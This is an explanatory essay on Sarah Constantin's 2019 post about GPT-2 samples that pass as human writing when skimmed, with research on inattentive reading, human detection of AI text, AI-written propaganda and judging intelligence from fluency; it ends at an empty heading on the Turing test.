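# Sarah Constantin's "Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences"

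## The February 2019 post and its argument

Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) is a short blog essay about what happens when people read machine-written text without paying attention. Constantin looked at passages that OpenAI, an AI company, had published to demonstrate its new language model, GPT-2. The passages look like ordinary human writing to someone who skims for style and key words without checking whether the sentences fit together, but they stop making sense when read carefully. She concluded that readers who make no effort rely on shallow pattern-matching, and that fluent language is poor evidence that the person or machine that produced it can reason.

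Constantin took a doctorate in mathematics at Yale in 2015 and then worked in data science and machine learning.

### GPT-2 and its samples

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, start from a standard way of writing the probability of a whole text as a product:

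p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one piece (a word or part of a word) given everything before it. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the pieces that came next in the training texts get higher probabilities. To write, the program takes an opening, computes probabilities for the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For the published samples, the researchers kept only the most probable candidates at each step (40 in the paper's examples) and drew from these at random, which is why one opening can lead to many different continuations. The program never goes back to revise an earlier sentence.

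OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The company released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, citing the danger that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam. Most outsiders therefore had to judge the full model mainly by the examples OpenAI chose to publish.

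OpenAI had chosen the samples with some care. Its staff wrote the opening of each one, and OpenAI printed the number of tries beside each continuation. The best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, took ten tries, and Radford and colleagues label it as cherry-picked from 10 samples. A report of stolen nuclear material, a mock announcement of GPT-2 and a battle scene with Tolkien's Legolas and Gimli were all first tries. A gossip item about Miley Cyrus took two tries, and a homework essay on the American Civil War took five. A speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a tirade against recycling took twenty-five each.

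OpenAI admitted that it had also hand-chosen which samples to show, a further layer of selection it called "meta-cherry-picking", but it thought the samples were "not too unrepresentative". The model produced reasonable text in about half of its tries on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical or esoteric subjects. OpenAI also listed typical faults, including repetition, abrupt changes of topic and failures to model the world, such as writing about fires that burn under water.

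Because the samples were selected from the model's better attempts, the errors Constantin lists are stronger evidence of its weaknesses. Her report that the samples pass when skimmed, however, is weaker evidence that its typical output would.

### Skimming and reading

Constantin says what genre each of the eight samples seemed to be when she skimmed it. For example, the unicorn story seemed like a science press release, the Civil War essay like the work of a real C-student, and the recycling piece like a right-wing screed. She writes that she would not have noticed anything wrong in any of them. She then reads with focus and quotes the problems she finds in four.

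The unicorn story has the most errors. A scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, but Ovid was a Roman poet whose name has nothing to do with horns. In the next sentence, the unicorns have four horns instead of one. Later in the story, some people believe that the creatures arose when a human and a unicorn met in a time before civilisation, which is circular because a unicorn must already have existed. Constantin doesn't mention that the unicorns descend from a lost race of people in one paragraph and from a lost alien race two paragraphs later.

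Her example from the mock announcement of GPT-2 is subtler. One sentence describes the project as a step towards large language systems "without task-specific training data". The next begins "That is", as if restating the first, but it makes a different claim by describing a system with no explicit rules for producing text. A translation program that learns from pairs of matched sentences has task-specific data and needs no hand-written rules, while a program built entirely from hand-written rules needs no training data. To notice the error, the reader has to know what the terms mean as well as concentrate.

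In the Tolkien sample, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk while the heroes march out through a thicket, which could make sense if the march took all day. Other lines are harder to explain. Gimli, who is a dwarf, addresses someone else as "dwarf", and the text places him in the thick of a battle in which he took no part.

Constantin points out two absurdities in the Kennedy sample. Scientists rebuild the president's brain from tissue collected around his upper chest, and a human brain is said to measure about one and a half cubic centimetres, roughly a thousandth of its real size. The chest detail is still odd in the full passage, but less silly than her question about it implies, because the scientists analyse the chest sample together with material from the original brain. The prompt was for an acceptance speech, and the continuation begins with two paragraphs of one, about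 destiny, freedom and the men of the Continental Army, before it turns into an e-mail about tissue. Both absurdities come from the e-mail. She quotes nothing from the speech, which contains so few definite claims that there is little in it to contradict.

She lists no flaws in the other four samples. In a single sentence, the Civil War essay describes a common view of the war as entirely about the South and not about the South at all. The recycling tirade condemns recycling as destructive but ends by asking how to keep the recycling process running efficiently. The nuclear theft report is much more coherent. Its worst error is placing Research Triangle Park, which is in North Carolina, at the University of Cincinnati, and a careful reader who had never heard of the park would not notice the mistake. The Miley Cyrus item is repetitive but otherwise has almost no flaws. The samples do fall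 apart under close reading, as Constantin claims, but some much more than others. Short pieces in a rigid format hold up far better than stories and arguments, which have to stay consistent with what came before.

One of her observations does not depend on selected samples, because Radford and colleagues also print continuations that they did not pick for quality, including one on the history of Spain and one on the ghosts in the video game Pac-Man. Constantin read the Spanish history with interest and found it obviously absurd. In it, a Ferdinand IX wins the Battle of Poitiers in 1189, and the Reconquista ends and later resumes. She does not care about video games, so her eyes glazed over at the Pac-Man text and it looked unobjectionable to her, although it has ghosts firing projectiles and the player pressing the space bar to reveal the doors of a safe house, none of which happens in the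 game. She concludes that her mind constantly decides what is worth focusing on, and that GPT-2's output is a useful test of one's own attention. That may be right, but people also tend to know more about what interests them, and a reader who had never played Pac-Man could study the passage closely and still not realize that the projectiles are wrong.

Constantin then infers that OpenAI had achieved the ability to "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot", a phrase that readers often repeat. "Autopilot" is her word for reading or listening without effortful attention. Her version of the test is much looser than Turing's, in which a judge who knows that one party may be a machine can ask any question to find out which, and decides from the written replies. Constantin's reader has no such suspicion, asks no questions, and sees a finished text that a person chose from as many as twenty-five.

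She adds that a few acquaintances could find nothing weird or mistaken in the samples even when asked to look for flaws. She presents this as further cause for alarm, but it fits poorly with her explanation that readers miss the errors because they aren't concentrating, since people looking for errors are not on autopilot in any ordinary sense. Either the request did not make them concentrate, or concentrating was not enough.

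### Hanson's babblers

Constantin turns to the economist Robin Hanson to extend her argument from readers to people in general. Hanson's *Better Babblers* describes knowing how to write as knowing how words correlate. A writer needs to know which word to start with, which second word goes best with the first, which third word fits those two, and so on. Each step is a higher "order" of correlation, and the same scheme applies at larger scales, such as choosing what kind of second chapter should follow the first. A computer can get the lowest orders directly from word frequencies in a large collection of text. Simple statistical models can capture somewhat higher orders, and machine learning with enough data can capture still higher ones. Hanson thinks much of what people know beyond that consists of very high-order correlations that come from "deep" structures of concepts, which do not reduce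 to knowing which words go together.

Hanson's evidence comes from his eighteen years as a professor. He tries to teach the deep structure, but the median student learns mostly low-order correlations: which words to use, which go together, which have pleasant associations. When the deep answer to an exam question differs from the one those associations suggest, most students get it wrong. He finds the same thing in polite conversation, in inspirational TED talks and in public intellectuals who hold forth on quantum mechanics. He calls this way of talking "babbling". It has meaning and can be comforting or exciting, but an ignorant audience often credits it with more understanding than went into it. He predicted that as machines improved at statistics, they would get better at babbling, and people would change how they talk to sound different from them.

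Constantin argues that if a lot of human speech is babble, a machine that babbles well will match a lot of it, whether or not it understands anything. She thought GPT-2 babbled better than the New Age Bullshit Generator, a program that turns out spiritual-sounding phrases. She had half-joked that the program was useful for cheering herself up, but it never quite had the aura of real inspirational writing, and GPT-2 did. GPT-2's continuations of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* also sounded to her like Ginsberg without implying his beliefs. In one, Moloch, the monster of the poem, has a heart that cries for justice.

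Constantin borrows the term "low-order correlations" from Hanson, but her explanation loses his distinction between low and high orders. She describes using them as producing sentences that are statistically likely to follow the sentences before them. That description fits a language model of any quality, including one that had captured Hanson's deep structures, since those also affect what is likely to come next. GPT-2 could take account of up to 1,024 preceding pieces of text, many more than the two or three words of Hanson's opening illustration, so its design does not settle whether it was limited to low-order correlations. The evidence that it was babbling has to come from the errors in its samples.

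### The argument in steps

Constantin writes informally and does not number her premises. Set out in order, they run as follows, with the support for each in brackets.

1. A person who skims GPT-2's samples takes them for human writing. (Introspection: this is Constantin's account of her own reading.)
2. The same samples contain contradictions and absurdities that a careful reader can find. (Anyone can check this against the printed texts.)
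3. Skimming readers respond to style and key words, and do not test whether the sentences fit together. (An inference from the two claims above, with more introspection behind it.)
4. GPT-2 can supply the style and the key words without an ability to reason. (An inference from its errors. Constantin says at the outset that she will not discuss the machine learning.)
5. Much human talk is also babble. (Anecdote: Hanson's impressions of students and speakers, which Constantin does not think exaggerated.)
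6. People who reason badly can seem bright in conversation. (Anecdote: job applicants and schoolteachers whom Constantin had met.)

Conclusion: fluency that satisfies an inattentive audience is no sign of reasoning, and people on autopilot are doing much the same thing as GPT-2.

The two halves of the conclusion need different support. If GPT-2 could not reason, its samples are enough to show that text written without reasoning can satisfy a skimming reader. Showing how often this happens, and to how many readers, requires experiments, and Constantin had none. She did suggest one, which would test whether people's ability to spot GPT-2's text varies with the brain waves associated with concentration.

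The post's conclusion about people is harder to support. Two processes can produce similar results and work quite differently, so the fact that a machine's text fools skimmers does not show that skimmers think like the machine. Constantin's examples also compare GPT-2's writing with people's reading on autopilot. Only Hanson's claim concerns people who produce language without thinking, and it rests on one professor's experience of marking essays.

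Constantin also draws a rule for readers from the argument, "default to null", which means treating a passage you did not understand as if you had never read it. She links the argument to her older hypothesis that the machine learning of the time could do effortless pattern recognition but generally could not do effortful attention or explicit reasoning.

### The title

In discussions of AI, a general intelligence is a system that can handle many kinds of problems, including new ones. People are the standard example, so the title is provocative. Constantin made the point more plainly in a reply to a reader of her blog, writing that unfocused humans "are probably doing something very similar to a bot".

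A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Constantin also posted the essay, objected that the title makes a category error by treating a temporary state, not concentrating, as the loss of an overall capacity, general intelligence. People don't lose that capacity when they daydream, just as swimmers don't lose the ability to swim when they sit down. The commenter added that no clear line separates concentrating from not concentrating, because a normal person moves between them without warning, sometimes for a good reason (something did not make sense) and sometimes for no reason.

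Taken literally, the title is wrong, because it confuses a temporary state with a capacity. The best defense is that it describes what a person is doing at the time, which is all a casual test can observe. Someone who chats with a stranger or scrolls through an article sees a performance and infers a capacity behind it. If a program without the capacity can give the same performance, the inference fails for humans too. On this reading, the title avoids the confusion, because it means only that people who are not concentrating give no evidence of general intelligence.

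The reply does not justify the comparison with a bot, however. A person on autopilot can snap out of it, and Constantin describes her mind as constantly judging which passages deserve attention, so some part of her was monitoring the text while she skimmed. GPT-2 gave a one-horned animal four horns and carried on to the next word. The commenter's remark about the missing line also somewhat weakens the idea of a Turing test against people on autopilot. If attention comes in degrees, such a test has no fixed standard, and a text that passes with a reader who is barely awake may fail with one who is only a little bored.

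### Publication

The essay appeared on Constantin's blog, Otium, and on LessWrong on 25 February 2019, eleven days after OpenAI announced GPT-2. LessWrong later curated it, which means the site recommended it to all its readers. The curator reported that, like Constantin, they had found GPT-2's paragraphs basically fine when skimming. In September 2019 Skynet Today, which covers AI news, republished the essay with Constantin's permission. Its editors remarked that the essay dealt with the original GPT-2 but applied equally to the larger versions that had recently attracted more fearful coverage. They had the sequence slightly wrong, because OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, from smallest to largest, and the samples Constantin read in February had come from the largest version.

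## Whether inattentive readers miss nonsense

Constantin's evidence about readers came from her own reading and from a few acquaintances. A LessWrong commenter objected that the part about the acquaintances was hard to test, since it depended on whom she had asked, and wanted data. Nobody seems to have run the brain-wave experiment she proposed. But psychologists have been putting errors into texts since at least 1981 to see who notices, and their results support part of her claim. People miss nonsense, and they miss more of it when their minds wander, but they also miss a good deal when they are trying to catch it.

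### The Moses illusion

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, and then included four like this one. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants fell for the distorted questions 52.3% of the time despite knowing the relevant facts. The rate dropped to 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson used true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

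A common explanation, partial matching, is that people compare a question with what they remember and answer as soon as enough of it fits. Moses fits well enough because he is a major figure from the same part of the Bible, while Nixon doesn't. GPT-2's "Ovid's Unicorn" may go unnoticed for the same reason, since a classical name suits a mythical animal. This is close to what Constantin means by shallow pattern-matching, but her account has difficulty with Erickson and Mattson's participants, who were answering short questions after a warning rather than skimming an article.

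Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss fewer distortions when money is at stake. In their first experiment, German students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and could always choose "can't say". They fell for 49% of the distorted ones. In a second experiment, online, the rate was still 52% when the researchers counted only questions for which the participant could afterwards supply the correct name. In a later experiment, some students won 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, with up to €12 at stake. They fell for an average of 8.05 out of 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.58 for students with nothing at stake. The money reduced the illusion by only 16%, so lack of effort explains at most a small part of it.

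In Song and Schwarz's *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, a hard-to-read font also made people less likely to fall for the Moses question, but they gave fewer correct answers to the ordinary question about Noah. The font seems to have made them distrust their first association whether or not it was right.

### When a story turns to gibberish

Trick questions take only seconds to read, so psychologists study lapses over longer stretches of reading with stories that stop making sense partway through. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, a meta-analysis, reports that people's minds wander for about 20–40% of the time they spend reading.

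Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler (2015), in *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering*, describe a typical version of the task. Students read a story written for seven-year-olds, one word at a time, and press a key when it turns to gibberish. The gibberish keeps its grammar but has the wrong nouns, as in "The boys needed box to go to the money". It continues until the reader notices or five sentences have gone by. In an earlier experiment by Schooler, Smallwood and colleagues, failing to notice was associated with mind wandering, which the researchers measured by interrupting people to ask what they were thinking about. Mooneyham and Schooler (2013), in *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering*, interpret this as a failure to build a model of what the text says.

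Alert readers can notice nonsense within a few words. In *Meditation Training Influences Mind Wandering and Mindless Reading* (2016), Zanesco, King and colleagues gave a similar task to 29 experienced meditators. At the start of a three-month retreat, they read about 4.3 words of gibberish before noticing it, and at the end about 3.4. They were off task at 8% of the random checks before the retreat and 4% after it. In a second study, people on a one-month retreat improved from 3.6 words to 3.2, while a similar group who stayed at home went from 5.1 to 5.3.

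*Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply* (Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert, 2012) reports the experiment closest to Constantin's claim. The researchers advertised it as "relaxed reading" and tried to make readers' attention drift. Thirty German high-school students lay back in an easy chair with a footstool and read 50 stories from elementary-school textbooks on a dimmed screen, which took them two and three-quarter hours on average. The researchers planted 48 errors in each student's reading, about one every four and a half pages. They showed the students examples beforehand and told them to press the space bar at each error.

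The students overlooked 39% of the errors in the first half of the session and 44% in the second. They pressed the bar at only 7% and 3% of the normal sentences that served as a comparison, so they weren't pressing at random. Schad and colleagues combined the two kinds of response in a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of errors noticed) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means the reader cannot tell errors from ordinary text. The students scored 1.90 and 2.15.

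How much the students missed depended on the kind of error. Invented words were the easiest to notice ("The wall was begrothed from big worked stones"). Misplaced words and statements that clash with common knowledge, such as buying hamsters for the school bathroom, were harder. In the half of the session that tested contradictions between neighbouring sentences, the students noticed these less often than clashes with common knowledge. They noticed gibberish least often in both halves. So the students were worst at noticing errors that a reader can catch only by putting meanings together. GPT-2's description of unicorns with one horn and then four contains an error of this kind.

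Eye-tracking gives some reason to think that readers miss errors partly through inattention, not just because the errors are hard to spot. Readers normally look longer at long or rare words and at the ends of sentences. Schad and colleagues found that these effects weakened just before an error that the reader missed, so attention had lapsed before the reader reached the error. Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, in *Eye movements during mindless reading*, had also found that eye movements respond less to the words when the reader's mind wanders.

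Mind wandering is somewhat different from skimming. Constantin's skimmer still follows the style and key words, while a person whose mind has wandered may be thinking about something else. To separate the two, Schad and colleagues excluded from their eye-movement analysis any case where the reader had looked at fewer than half the words in the error sentence. Skimmers probably wouldn't notice more contradictions than these students did, but the experiment didn't measure them separately.

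### Do skimmers repair the text?

A commenter on LessWrong proposed an explanation that is "more flattering to humans". People overlook a doubled "the" because the mind corrects small errors without their noticing, and skimmers may do the same with meaning, turning a half-contradictory text into the nearest sensible one. On this view, the reader of the unicorn story fits the text to a coherent picture of the world, which GPT-2 lacked. Two other readers recognised the experience. One had taken the nonsense for sloppy writing, and the other compared the experience to rescuing food from a pan with a burnt bottom.

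Schad and colleagues thought that readers might unknowingly reorder gibberish into sense, and they designed their other errors not to resemble any sensible sentence. One of their gibberish sentences is "On all classmates, he congratulates his birthdays and the teacher". Almost anyone can see what it was supposed to mean, which may be why gibberish was the hardest kind of error to catch.

Dixon and Li (2013), in *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions*, loosely test the comparison with "the". They had people look for the letter e while reading. People missed it more often in "the" and other function words, and found more e's overall when they were paying attention, but attention did not change the extra difficulty with "the". This suggests that some oversights occur in normal reading, without a lapse in attention. However, missing a letter is very different from repairing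 an argument.

The two explanations predict different things. Someone who has repaired a passage should be able to say what it means and should remember the corrected version. Someone who only matched patterns should remember the topic and tone but be unable to say what follows from the passage. Repair works only when a sensible reading is close to the text, so only a pattern-matcher should miss errors that have no fix, as long as the vocabulary suits the subject.

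There is evidence that inattentive readers sometimes repair nonsense into something sensible and sometimes only feel that they understand it. People who fall for the Moses question have understood a sensible question, the one about Noah, and answered it correctly. But *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* describes another illusion, in which the sentence has no sensible meaning to recover. People readily accept sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", and are surprised to find they can't explain what such a sentence means. They felt they understood it without having repaired its meaning, as Constantin's account predicts. Nobody seems to have tried both tests on GPT-2's samples, so it is unknown how much of her own skimming was repair.

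### Can people tell that a machine wrote it?

The experiments described so far used errors that researchers planted. The early evidence on GPT-2's writing came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that 72% of one group in their research judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 articles from the model's output, as with the published samples.

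If "credible" had meant "written by a human" and half the articles had been GPT-2's, readers would have correctly classified 83% of the real articles and 28% of GPT-2's. Their accuracy would have been (0.83 + 0.28) / 2, or about 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

But finding an article credible is different from thinking a person wrote it. The 17% who did not find the Times credible presumably didn't think a robot had written it, and a reader can believe an article while knowing that it came from a machine. According to a Brookings account of the research, readers could point to dubious grammar or facts and still conclude that a story was authentic. Some of GPT-2's success therefore came from readers who noticed the flaws and excused them, like the LessWrong reader who blamed a sloppy writer.

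Kreps, McCain and Brundage concluded in the fuller paper, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), that people largely could not tell GPT-2's text from human writing. For one experiment, Kreps and colleagues gave three sizes of the model the opening of a Times story about North Korea and recruited 125 people online for each version. OpenAI published average credibility scores from the Cornell work in November 2019: 6.07 out of 10 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for the full 1.5 billion. The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI gave as a reason for releasing the full model.

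Later studies asked readers directly whether a text was written by a human or a machine. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-2's much larger successor GPT-3, used short news articles. Readers were right 52% of the time with the largest model and 86% of the time with a deliberately bad one. They spent longer on the larger models' articles but judged them less accurately. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) used stories, news and recipes. Untrained readers scored 58% on GPT-2 and 50% on GPT-3, and brief training raised the GPT-3 figure to at most 55%.

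Readers who often use language models can be much better at detecting AI-generated text than those who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five people who often used the models for writing. A majority vote of the five was wrong about one article. People with little experience of the models did hardly better than chance. The experienced readers looked for overused words and formulaic structures, as well as qualities that are harder to define, such as originality.

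This casts some doubt on Constantin's idea that focused logical thought might be the only way to detect a bot. Attention surely helped, but the inexperienced readers were paying attention too, and they didn't know what to look for. Much of what the experienced readers knew was about style, which is what Constantin thought skimmers respond to. Readers who have learned to recognize surface patterns can do better than readers who search carefully for contradictions, particularly if the text contains none.

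### Default to null

Constantin writes that failing to take in a paragraph because she wasn't concentrating feels exactly like failing to take it in because a bot wrote it and it made no sense. In the first case, she assumes the fault is hers and takes the author's word for it, a habit she calls "default to humility". She wanted to replace it with "default to null", which means treating the passage as unread, neither concluding that it is false nor counting it as something learned.

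This is a sensible rule about belief, even when the author is human. Readers lose little by following it, because they can always go back to a difficult passage they care about. But they have to notice that they didn't understand. Zedelius and colleagues note that people are usually aware of only a small proportion of their lapses. In their experiment, they convinced students that a fake eye-tracker was monitoring their minds, then offered them money for catching their own lapses. The students caught themselves more often, without any increase in mind wandering overall. So awareness can improve, as Constantin hoped, though people rarely read the news under such conditions.

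The advice also suits GPT-2's errors better than those of current models, which are more often false statements in clear, well-organised prose. It gives a reader who understands such a statement no reason to disregard it. Even readers who know the truth can miss the error. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, give the example of readers who see nothing wrong with a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, and later show that they know it is the Pacific.

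Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Incentives and feedback weakened the pattern without removing it. The people who were misled had read a clear answer and believed it, rather than skimmed past an unintelligible paragraph. Checking the answer would have helped them, but "default to null" doesn't require that of readers who think they have understood.

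### Cheap deception

Constantin expected text generators to make it "incredibly easy and cheap to fool people" and to manipulate social movements. She thought the longer-term effects might be good if people learned to notice when they were on autopilot. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that fooling people would be so easy, and saw no reason why machine-written propaganda should be more effective than the human kind. The commenter argued that people had already learned to resist advertising by muting commercials and teaching children to look for the underlying message, and that they would read machine-written propaganda alongside work from publishers they trusted.

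The early evidence supported the commenter. By November 2019, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Kreps and colleagues found that reading GPT-2's articles did little to change people's views on policy.

More capable models can write persuasive text. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took articles from real covert campaigns, many of them linked to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write new ones on the same themes. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles were almost as persuasive as the originals and cost very little to produce.

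*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a real campaign. A website with ties to Russia published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it began using a language model to rewrite news stories. Survey respondents found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The commenter was right that machine text need not be more convincing than human propaganda, and Constantin was right that it is cheaper to produce.

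## What fluent writing or talk reveals about ability

Constantin thinks a fluent text shows nothing about its writer's ability to reason. She bases this on people she had met or whose writing she had read.

### The applicants, the teachers and the bloggers

Constantin found all the job applicants she interviewed "bright and impressive", but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem. Those who solved it hadn't seemed any brighter in conversation than those who failed. She had also taught public school teachers, who were worse at formal mathematical reasoning on tests than she had imagined people could be, but were witty, engaging and warm after hours. She found personal blogs by intellectually disabled people, who by definition score poorly on IQ tests, as funny, creative and relatable as anyone else's. She concluded that lacking whatever ability IQ and maths tests measure doesn't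 affect how well someone comes across socially, or even how smart they seem.

Of Constantin's examples, only the job applicants are direct evidence about seeming smart. She describes the teachers as warm and witty, which is different, and doesn't compare them with colleagues who were good at maths. She does compare applicants who solved a maths problem with those who couldn't, but one problem under interview pressure is a rough measure of ability, and employers tend to interview people who already look good on paper. The bloggers are probably not typical of intellectually disabled people, since they chose to write for the public.

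### When an impression is evidence

An impression is evidence of ability only if able people make it more often than others do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of applicants can do a job and that 90% of those able applicants seem bright in the interview. Out of 1,000 applicants, 200 are able, and 180 of them seem bright. If 90% of the other 800 also seem bright, that adds 720 people, so 180 of the 900 who seem bright are able. That is still 20%, so the employer learns nothing about applicants' ability from how bright they seem.

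In general, if a share *q* of the less able applicants seem bright, then

P(able, given bright) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *q*)

With *q* at 60%, the chance that a bright-seeming applicant is able rises to 27%, and with *q* at 30% it rises to 43%.

Constantin's "no effect" means that the two groups seem bright equally often, which is a much stronger claim than saying that many people who reason badly seem bright. Even with *q* at 60%, nearly three-quarters of the bright-seeming applicants can't do the job, so an interviewer would have plenty of experiences like hers. A dull impression would be more informative, because only 20 able applicants would make one, compared with 320 of the others. A dull-seeming applicant would have about a 6% chance of being able.

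### Guessing a stranger's intelligence

A LessWrong commenter disagreed with Constantin, claiming to learn a significant amount about almost anyone's IQ from a few minutes of conversation. Given nine people with IQs spaced evenly from 70 to 130, the commenter expected to put most of them in the correct half. This is a fairly modest claim. The middle person, with an IQ of 100, belongs to neither half, and coin tosses would place at least five of the other eight correctly 36% of the time. Another reader replied that people change how they speak to suit whoever they are with, and that an immigrant with poor English may have an engineering degree.

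Psychologists had studied the question for decades. *Convergence of Stranger Ratings of Personality and Intelligence* (Borkenau and Liebler, 1993) found that strangers' ratings of intelligence were related to test scores only if the strangers had watched a film with sound. *Thin slices of behavior as cues of personality and intelligence* (Borkenau et al., 2004), which used 15 filmed episodes and 600 participants, reported that judgments from such clips strongly predicted test scores.

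Sound may matter a great deal when people judge intelligence. A LessWrong reader looked up a 2003 study by Murphy, Hall and Colvin and found a correlation of 0.37 between judged and measured intelligence when the judges had video with sound, but only 0.04 when they had a transcript (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). With about 80 participants, either figure could easily be off by 0.2. But the transcript is the closest of the study's conditions to reading a blog or a GPT-2 sample, and judgments based on it had almost no relation to measured intelligence.

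Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, gave eight intelligence tests to 88 men in Germany. They filmed the men reading newspaper headlines aloud, miming a word and trying to make the experimenter laugh. Sixteen women watched the clips, and their average rating of each man's intelligence correlated at 0.34 with his test results. In a second study, 763 Australian students rated each other's intelligence after three-minute speed dates, and these ratings correlated at only 0.12 with scores on a vocabulary test.

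These figures can be turned into the chance of putting a random person in the correct half, as the commenter hoped to do. If impressions and scores together follow a normal distribution with correlation *r*, then

chance of the correct half = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

With a correlation of 0.34, someone could pick the more intelligent of two random people 61% of the time, and with 0.12, 54% of the time. The commenter's nine people would be easier to rank because their IQs are more spread out than usual. Students at one university probably differ less in intelligence than the general population, which may have lowered the speed-dating figure.

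Some things that make people seem clever have little to do with their test scores. The women in the first study thought funnier men were more intelligent, but the funnier men did not score higher, which fits Constantin's experience with the teachers. Driebe and colleagues also cite 2001 research by Reynolds and Gifford, in which fluent speakers seemed more intelligent but did no better on the tests. According to Innovations Report's *The sound of intellect*, Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder of the University of Chicago found that recruiters thought job candidates more intelligent when they heard a pitch than when they read the same words.

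Other cues are more useful for judging intelligence. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 198 people watched one-minute videos of 50 others and judged their intelligence. The more accurate judges relied on how clearly the speakers pronounced their words, on their vocabulary and on what they said.

So Constantin's "no effect" is too strong, though it is close to right for a three-minute chat, and she may be right about fluency in particular. Knowing someone longer doesn't seem to make people much better at judging their intelligence. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* quotes a correlation of only 0.29 between measured intelligence and ratings by acquaintances.

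### Fluent machines

Fluent writing is still a fair sign of some kinds of competence in people. Someone who writes a clear page about tax law has usually had to learn some tax law first. That link depends on how people learn to write, and language models learn differently. GPT-2 could imitate the style of a news report well before it could keep the facts in one consistent. If programs that can reason and programs that can't both write fluently, then fluency isn't evidence either way about whether a program can reason, as in the made-up interviews.

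Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to ability in general. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. An IQ test may be informative about people because human skill at its puzzles tends to go with other skills. An AI system can have a "strange" mixture of abilities, superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at others that people find easy, so a high score on such a test doesn't imply that it has those other skills. Nor does a ridiculous mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, imply general stupidity, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't imply that people lack general intelligence.

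The two philosophers also reject a single scale of intelligence. Placing systems on one would require listing every kind of task and deciding how much each counts, and equally reasonable choices would give different rankings. This argument is convincing when each of two systems is better at something, but a system that beats another at every task ranks higher whatever the weights. Their warning about single failures also applies only weakly to GPT-2, because its samples went wrong in several genres.

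*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily people can mistake a machine's style for ability. Developers at the time were training small, freely available models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some reported that the results were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande and colleagues made their own imitations from models of three sizes, the smallest of which was the full GPT-2. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without being told which was which. They judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

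Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest model scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training didn't improve general knowledge or coding either. The models had learned ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without imitation training did the same 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained one did so 81% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation answer, about two machine-learning methods, had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

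The crowd workers were partly right, because the imitations did follow instructions better than the original models, and a well-organised answer is part of what people want. Imitation could also improve accuracy when the examples matched the task: training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers raised the largest model's score to 27. But a worker who didn't know the subject could not tell a confident right answer from a confident wrong one without looking it up. The researchers also used GPT-4, a stronger model, as a judge, and its ratings followed the same pattern. Any public ranking of models based on readers' votes is open to this error.

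### The Turing test

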